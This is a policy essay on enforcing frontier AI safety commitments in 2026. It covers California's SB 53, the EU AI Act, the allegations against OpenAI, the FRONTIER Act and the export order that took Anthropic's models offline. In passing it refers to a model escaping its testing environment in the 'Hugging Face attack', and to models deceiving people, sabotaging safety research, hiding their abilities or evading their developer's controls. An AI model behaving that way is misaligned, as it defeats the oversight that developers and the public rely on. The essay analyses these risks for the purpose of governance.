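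These duties are general, so in July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that independent experts had drafted after consulting companies and campaign groups. A company that signs the code can rely on it to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has the same duties and must show in some other adequate way that it meets them.

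Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Like SB 53, the safety chapter requires a framework, but it specifies more of its content. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Before putting a model on the market, the signatory must send the Commission a report on it. The signatory must also let qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe or that it could not find suitable evaluators.

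Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to fifteen days. Serious cybersecurity breaches must be reported within five days. The cybersecurity category fits the Hugging Face attack much better than anything in SB 53 does, though OpenAI could dispute how far the reporting duty extends to unreleased models.

The Commission gained its full enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it sets the amount, it takes commitments under the code into account.

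In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, mainly the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but kept the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. By December 2026 it had held its new powers for only four months. The Commission took two years from opening a case against X to impose its first fine under a different EU law, on online platforms, in December 2025, so a lack of early penalties under the Act would not mean much.

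| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside check | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | Annual audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
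| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code | Independent evaluation in most cases under the code | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The Midas Project's allegations

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported on February 10 that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework called for extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

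OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had said the same in the safety report it published with the model. It also said that, based on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment, the model had not shown such autonomy, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this.

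OpenAI's case has two weak points. A safety report published on release day is a poor place to clarify a rule that the release has to satisfy. And if no definitive test exists, OpenAI's own experts effectively decided whether it had a duty. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, found the framework's wording unambiguous. But a framework that a company wrote as a voluntary plan may well have gaps that nobody noticed until a law made it binding, and a court might weigh that in OpenAI's favor.

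The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Midas Project's second set of allegations, made in September, is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. The company promised in it to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: offensive hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI had violated the law at least three times that year.

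OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had tested these models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices matched particular regulations. That may excuse the missing label for hacking, since OpenAI had given Astra its highest cyber rating. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, the danger behind the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI published no equivalent rating for it.

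The four categories match those in the European code, and OpenAI presumably took them from there. If so, SB 53 may have made a European commitment enforceable in California, although nobody in the state's government chose the categories.

OpenAI's two documents resemble the split that Shirley Wiegand proposed for the library code, but OpenAI seems to have followed its own Preparedness Framework more closely than the legal document. Both may be binding, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework also fits that description.

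State officials have so far put more effort into the Hugging Face attack. In a letter to OpenAI, a coalition of state attorneys general complained that the company had failed to confirm that its testing environment was actually isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, opened a formal investigation in August. His office served a subpoena at the end of September and said that it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

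The caption of the complaint Bonta filed in November does not mention SB 53. The older laws he cited instead were probably more useful, because SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation but gives no express power to stop a company's conduct. No company is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53 yet.

The complaint also indicates that the state had learned little through official channels. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If the act had required a report of every serious loss of control, Bonta would have had a clear violation to pursue instead of a dispute over documents.

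### A fine compared with a month's delay

Suppose a developer has just over $500 million in annual revenue, barely enough to count as large under SB 53. Its framework requires a safeguard that is not ready, and waiting for it would delay a new model by one month. The company could release the model now and break its own framework.

Four assumptions keep the arithmetic simple.

- The month's delay costs the company 20 percent of a month's revenue, because some customers wait and others go to a rival.
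- The company commits one violation and receives the maximum fine if the state acts.
- The chance that the state finds out, sues and wins is one half.
- Reputation and other lawsuits do not matter, and a euro is worth a dollar.

A month's revenue is $500 million ÷ 12, or about $41.7 million. The delay costs 20 percent of that, about $8.3 million. The expected fine is 0.5 × $1 million, or $500,000. A company that thought only about money would release the model, and it would save more than $7 million even if it were certain to be caught.

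Under the European maximum of 3 percent of turnover, this company's fine would be $15 million rather than the fixed amount. The expected fine would be $7.5 million, still slightly less than the cost of waiting. The company would wait only if it thought the chance of a fine was above about 56 percent ($8.3 million ÷ $15 million).

| Annual revenue | Cost of a month's delay | Maximum California fine, one violation | 3 percent of turnover |
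| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 million | $8.3 million | $1 million | $15 million |
| $20 billion | $333 million | $1 million | $600 million |

The main advantage of a fine based on turnover is that it grows with the company, as the second row shows. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about 26 minutes of sales, but the break-even chance under the European fine stays at 56 percent.

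The result depends most on the assumption about lost sales. If customers bought the model a month later instead, the delay might cost 2 percent of a month's revenue, or about $830,000, and a $1 million fine would be enough to deter a developer that was certain to receive it. In a close race between developers, the loss could be far above 20 percent, and even the European fine would be too small. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum.

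The maximum fine also depends on how a court counts violations, because SB 53 does not define a single violation. The September allegation is that OpenAI released three models without tiers in four categories. A court could count one violation per model, for a maximum of $3 million, or one for each category in each model, for a maximum of $12 million. New York and Illinois could add their own fines once their laws take effect.

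A $1 million fine is still big enough to deter some breaches. Writing a missing report or assigning a risk tier costs very little, so even a modest chance of a fine should persuade a company to do it. The deterrent is weakest when the framework requires something expensive, such as holding back a finished product. SB 53 may do more to make companies keep their promises by making breaches easier to detect, through whistleblowers and compulsory reports, than by raising the penalty. An official finding that a company broke its own safety rules would also damage its reputation more than a watchdog's accusation does.

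### Lowering the duty by rewriting the framework

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told *Fortune*, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company can also change its rules whenever it wants.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside testers will approve the safeguards on any model that could help someone make a pathogen. The testers are running late, so on Monday the company changes "outside testers" to "our safety team", and on Tuesday it releases the model. Under SB 53, it has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification for the change. The Attorney General could argue that the old version still applied on Tuesday because it was the one the public could read, but could not make that argument if the company had published the change before releasing the model. "The outside tests took too long" would be an acceptable justification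 under the act, as long as it was true.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing suggests that the law may have contributed, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and competition between the companies was intense enough to explain the change on its own.

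The usual argument for letting companies revise their frameworks is that the rules have to keep up with new tests and dangers, and it applies to the act too. OpenAI's older framework apparently lacked a category for loss of control, and a law that froze frameworks in January 2026 might have prevented OpenAI from adding one.

SB 53 does place some limits on how a company can change its framework. The company cannot remove any of the ten topics, and it must publicly explain each material change. A dishonest explanation would violate the ban on misleading statements. Before 2026, a company could delete a sentence from its website without explanation, and the change might go unnoticed if nobody had saved the old page. Critics now at least have the new text and the company's stated reason for the change, which they can dispute.

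But the state cannot reject a bad reason. The act also treats stricter and weaker versions alike. A legislature could instead let companies tighten their frameworks immediately but make them wait sixty days before loosening them. It could also hold each model to the version in force when its training began. Either rule would leave room for corrections and make it harder for a company to change a promise just as keeping it became burdensome.

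New York's office can write rules to carry out the RAISE Act and may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks, but it has no clear power to decide that a framework is too weak.

A European company can also rewrite its framework, but the AI Act still requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission can object to an inadequate framework even if the company follows it perfectly. The disadvantage is that officials must judge what is adequate, and they may know less than the company or take too long. California avoided this problem by not asking its officials to make that judgment.

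### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could pre-empt all these state laws, meaning that federal law would replace them. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. It also blocks cities and counties from passing their own rules on the subject.

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws. New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act soon afterwards, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration has to persuade Congress to override it, find a federal agency with the authority to act, or win in court.

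It has tried the last two. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, opened an inquiry into overriding state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta opposed the inquiry in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* and promised to keep defending the state's laws. The agency would need to show that Congress had given it power over AI models, and no statute obviously does.

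xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, which deals with automated decisions about consumers, and in April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join the suit. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that xAI called the law's terms unconstitutionally vague and objected to Colorado regulating development work in other states. The objection about other states applies less to New York's act because the act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

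Free speech may be the more serious issue for SB 53. xAI has also sued over a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and forces the company to give up trade secrets. Sokhansanj thinks companies could use similar arguments against other transparency laws. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have complied with the training-data law without suing.

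Courts have long let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about their own products. But in 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because the reports forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A summary of test results looks more like a plain fact, while a company's account of which risks are catastrophic and how much safety is enough is closer to an opinion. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets, which seems a sensible precaution given the training-data dispute.

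OpenAI favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that eventually become the national standard. The phrase irritated Calvin, who thought it sounded like ordinary federalism. California and Illinois have prepared for a national standard. California can accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois can do the same for risk mitigation and audits if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent.

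*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reported in November that a comprehensive AI bill was before Congress but had not passed, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The bill's effect on SB 53 would depend on whether Congress replaced the state duties or only removed them. If it only removed them, companies could keep their frameworks on their websites, but no state could penalize them under these laws for failing to follow those frameworks.

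## Standards bodies, licences and the power to stop a release

The state laws require a developer to follow its framework but let the developer write it, and they do not expressly empower any official to stop a release because the model is dangerous. In 2026 the head of Google DeepMind, a bipartisan group in Congress and Anthropic each proposed ways to close these gaps in the United States. In June, with none of these proposals in force, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

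### What a promise needs before people can rely on it

A safety promise needs seven things before the public can rely on it as it relies on law.

1. A named duty-holder, meaning a particular person or company that must act. The American Library Association made promises that other people's libraries had to keep, so nobody owed Rose Beushausen her exhibit.
2. A testable duty, so that honest people with the same evidence would usually agree on whether the company has met it. A company that promises to "sufficiently minimize" a risk can defend almost any safeguards.
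3. A standard the company does not write alone. Otherwise it can deal with a difficult rule by rewriting it, as California's SB 53 still allows.
4. A verifier with access to the models, records and staff. METR saw doubts in Anthropic's private risk report that the public version left out, but it needs the company's permission to look again.
5. A body that can punish a breach or stop a release. The chemical industry's association never expelled anyone from Responsible Care, and its members improved no faster than other companies.
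6. A route for complaints. Employees and victims often know about a failure before officials do, but California does not have to review the reports it gets from the public.
7. Review by a court. Officials make mistakes, and some will be tempted to use a power to stop releases against a company they dislike.

Strong enforcement can sometimes make up for a loosely worded rule, as when Wisconsin's supreme court enforced the rule on "reasonable diligence" against lawyers. But a regulator with a precise rule and no access to a company's models would still have to rely on the company's account of what they can do.

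### How the brokers' self-regulator gets its force

Several of the 2026 proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that polices American stockbroking firms. It writes and enforces rules, licenses the people who sell securities, monitors trading for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members' fees fund it.

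This sounds like a trade association, but FINRA has powers that the chemical industry's association lacked, because of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and its later amendments:

1. A firm must register with the SEC before it can deal in securities with the public.
2. Nearly every such firm must also join a registered securities association, which in practice means FINRA.
3. FINRA proposes its rules to the SEC, which can reject most of them.
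4. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member that breaks a rule. An expelled firm can no longer deal with the public.
5. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court.

Congress did not make membership in the association compulsory until 1983. For nearly two decades before that, a firm could stay out if it accepted direct supervision by the SEC, so it could not escape regulation by leaving. A voluntary AI body would have no such backing, so a developer that disliked a ruling could resign and keep selling its models.

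### Hassabis's plan and the companies' version

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI on July 14, 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he described a body that would resemble FINRA, with federal oversight and funding mostly from industry. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board.

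The body would decide which models count as "frontier-class" by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. This avoids a weakness of SB 53, which relies on the amount of computation used in training. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. It would eventually write secret tests, so that companies could not train their models to pass them. Once the process had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

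That last stage would amount to a licence for each model and give the plan most of its force. But Hassabis set no date for it and did not say who would decide whether the tests worked. A company that expected to fail could always argue that the tests were not ready. He also left out appeals and complaints from the public.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases from its first day. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasted this "FAA for AI" with Hassabis's plan. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs before airlines can use them.

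By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which cites an article in The Information. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but dropped it from the plan during the summer after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They hoped to launch the authority by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors, but nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

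Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against creating such a body, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Unless companies were required to join, as brokers are, the authority could do little about one that stayed out.

Such a body might still be useful, because common tests would make companies' results easier to compare and Congress could later give its existing standards legal force, as state courts do with the American Bar Association's model rules. Until then, the three companies would have copied FINRA's funding model but not the law that requires brokers to obey FINRA.

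### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four more sponsors from both parties. In September, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that OpenAI backs the bill.

The bill's duties increase with the size of the company. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version had three levels:

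- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents.
- A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor every year. It counts as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years.
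- A very large developer must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization". The thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, which about five companies meet, by the estimate in *Congress moves at tech pace*.

The second level looks like SB 53, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could no longer satisfy the law with a weak one. The incident rule is also broader than California's, covering any loss of control of a frontier model even if nobody is hurt. It would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

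The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) licenses the verifiers of AI models rather than the models themselves. An applicant must prove its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests it will use. A verifier loses its licence if models it has verified prove to have inadequate protection, but it can keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives the verifier a strong reason to report problems in writing, even though the developer is its client.

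The weakest part is the standard the verifier has to apply, which accepts a very large developer's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of contributing to a pandemic that kills a million people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is 1 percent of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, and the model passes. A second verifier who puts the chance at 3 percent calculates an expected loss of $300 billion and rejects the model. No existing test is precise enough to show which verifier is right, and many people would reject the model at either probability.

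The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington.

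Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be criminal. In the earlier example, a month's delay would cost $333 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. If that company defied an order for thirty days, it would pay up to $300 million for one violation, before any criminal case. If it ignored its own framework for thirty days, it would pay at most $30 million, so the bill deters companies from defying an order much more than from breaking their own commitments.

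The summary includes no way for the public to file complaints. State attorneys general could choose to receive the companies' reports and sue over violations, so a victim would have to persuade one of them to act.

The bill had not left committee by late November. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had found no consensus in September, with Trump still opposed to regulation. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan outlined a revised version on November 19. The revision adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself and sets a federal floor, a term that normally means states may demand more. The July version would have barred states from doing so on the subjects it covered.

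California may act first. In November, a report that Governor Newsom commissioned recommended giving the state the power to order emergency shutdowns and place independent monitors inside AI companies. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January.

### The export order against Anthropic

The federal government has already stopped a release without any of this legislation. At the start of June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) gives its title as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

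On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under its export-control powers, and the company took its two most advanced models offline for everyone. Export controls normally restrict who abroad may receive a technology, but a company that serves users over the internet may have no reliable way to exclude only foreign users. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6.

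An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice. The description fits, since a licence is permission that someone needs before acting. Asking is "voluntary" only in that no statute requires it, and a developer that has watched a competitor lose its two best products for nearly three weeks has good reason to ask first.

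This arrangement has the one part of enforceable law that the pledges lack, a body that can stop a release, but it lacks most of the other parts. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without a published standard, outsiders could not judge whether Anthropic's models were too dangerous in June or had become safe enough by July. Court review is also weak, because Congress exempted decisions under the main export-control statute, passed in 2018, from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their authority, but judges are usually reluctant to second-guess the government on national security.

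Power without published rules is more useful than a pledge in an emergency, because it works on a company that does not want to cooperate. It is much less useful for making companies careful. Suppose a government order would cost a developer 300, good safeguards cost 40, and officials judge releases in one of two ways:

| | Chance of an order against a careful company | Chance of an order against a careless company | What the safeguards save |
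| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No published standard | 25% | 30% | 5% of 300 = 15 |
| Published standard | 5% | 30% | 25% of 300 = 75 |

A company that considers only cost buys the safeguards in the second case but not in the first, even though officials stop careless companies equally often in both. The deterrent depends on how much behaving well lowers a company's risk of being stopped. A company that does not know what officials want cannot lower that risk much, and may do better to spend the money on lobbyists.

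So neither arrangement passes the test. The public could quote the Joint Commitment, but had nobody to enforce it. The June directive provided an enforcer, but the public had no text to quote.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On June 10, two days before the directive, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous AI and that testing should be compulsory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company's proposal would let governments block or deter the deployment of models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and would base fines on a company's global revenue.

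By October Anthropic was asking Congress for something more cautious, in a confidential draft bill that Politico published on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a model could be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

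The Commerce Department could not issue the order itself. It would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from an independent evaluator's findings, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

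Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", objected that it does not tell the court to consider the harm to the public from leaving the model available. The objection is a little unfair, since the court could not reach that stage without evidence of an imminent catastrophe. But a judge who had found such a risk would then face a list of reasons not to act on it. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending one over catastrophic risk.

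The draft's evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could certify themselves. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress.

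Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. He attributes its weaknesses to Anthropic's wish to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" targeted it. That seems likely, since Anthropic had good reason after June to want a neutral decision-maker, and a federal judge is a reasonable choice.

The order of events matters more than whether a judge is involved. The FRONTIER Act lets officials act first and requires them to defend the decision soon afterwards, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model stays available while officials prepare a case and the court considers it. A mistaken order costs the company some weeks of sales, but nobody can reverse the effects of a pathogen that a model helped someone release. Courts can act within hours in an emergency, but probably not when they must decide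 a technical question without deferring to anyone who has tested the model.

Anthropic told Politico that the bill represented the proposals it had advocated since June, although "imminent" is a much harder condition to meet than "significant". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise the wording on state laws after the criticism.

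| Part | Hassabis plan | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Anthropic's draft | June order and export controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty-holder | Companies whose models reach set benchmark scores | Companies above 10^26 operations, with extra duties by size | Frontier developers | Any company that receives a directive |
| Testable duty | Pass the body's tests, once compulsory | Follow a framework; keep benefits above catastrophic risk | No imminent risk of mass harm | None published |
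| Who sets the standard | The standards body | The Commerce Department sets a minimum | Congress alone | The administration, in private |
| Verifier's access | Up to 30 days before release | Unredacted records at any time | Periodic evaluations | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release |
| Who can stop a model | The body, once a pass is compulsory | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court | The Commerce Department |
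| Court review | Not described | Soon after an order | Before any order | Very limited |

### Objections to licensing

The largest companies may end up controlling the body that judges them. They have the money and most of the experts, and strict rules can keep smaller competitors out of the market. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of wanting that. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this objection by imposing its heaviest duties only on the few companies that can afford them.

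Capture from the inside is harder to prevent. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry-funded testing to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the issuers whose securities they rated. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry representatives on its board, but they point out that public members can acquire conflicts of interest too. Their main remedy is to keep AI companies' money out of defining what "safe" means. Companies could fund shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would do the evaluations. Companies would also have to commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

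A second worry is that legislators will freeze today's ideas into law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that favours independent verification, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that trying to write perfect rules "and freezing them in place won't work". Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers can propose their own methods but lose their licence if those methods become obsolete. The Under Secretary must also review the minimum requirements every year.

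However, the bill is oddly rigid in letting the Under Secretary raise the computation threshold but not lower it, even if training becomes more efficient. Anthropic's June proposal started at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's figure.

There may also be too few people who can do the checking. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff and covered one question. If five companies each needed four such assessments every quarter, the work would occupy about 50 people all year. That is a small number for a government, but most people with the right skills work for the companies, often for much more than an evaluator could pay. Nguyen and colleagues propose scholarships, stable careers and rules on conflicts of interest. They also admit that there is no settled method for measuring these dangers, and propose that early evaluators state that their results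 are provisional.

That uncertainty is a good reason not to treat passing a test as proof of safety. It is a weaker argument against licensing, because companies face the same uncertainty when they decide on their own whether to release a model.

The Constitution limits how much power Congress can give a private body. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI authority whose decisions on releases were final would face the same objection. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids it, because the verifier only refers a danger to the Secretary, who makes the decision.

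Free speech is a less settled problem. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit struck down export licensing for encryption source code, partly because officials had too much discretion and the rules did not provide for prompt court review. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges decided. A court might treat a model's weights as a product instead of speech, since nobody can read them. If it treated them as speech, a law with clear criteria, short deadlines and quick appeals would have a much better chance of surviving than the June directive.

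Developers in other countries are harder to regulate. Hassabis would apply his test to frontier models from any country, whether or not their weights are public. The United States could enforce that against a foreign company that sold access to American customers or used American data centres, but it could not stop someone in another country from publishing weights. An American order would achieve little once thousands of people had copied them, so any effective check on open models has to come before release. The FRONTIER Act would treat releasing a model's weights as a substantial modification that requires a new report, but the developer could publish that report on the same day as the weights.

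International rules would help, but other governments may not accept the judgement of an American body, particularly one that American companies fund. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats on the body for allied governments. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission issued a non-binding call for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body.
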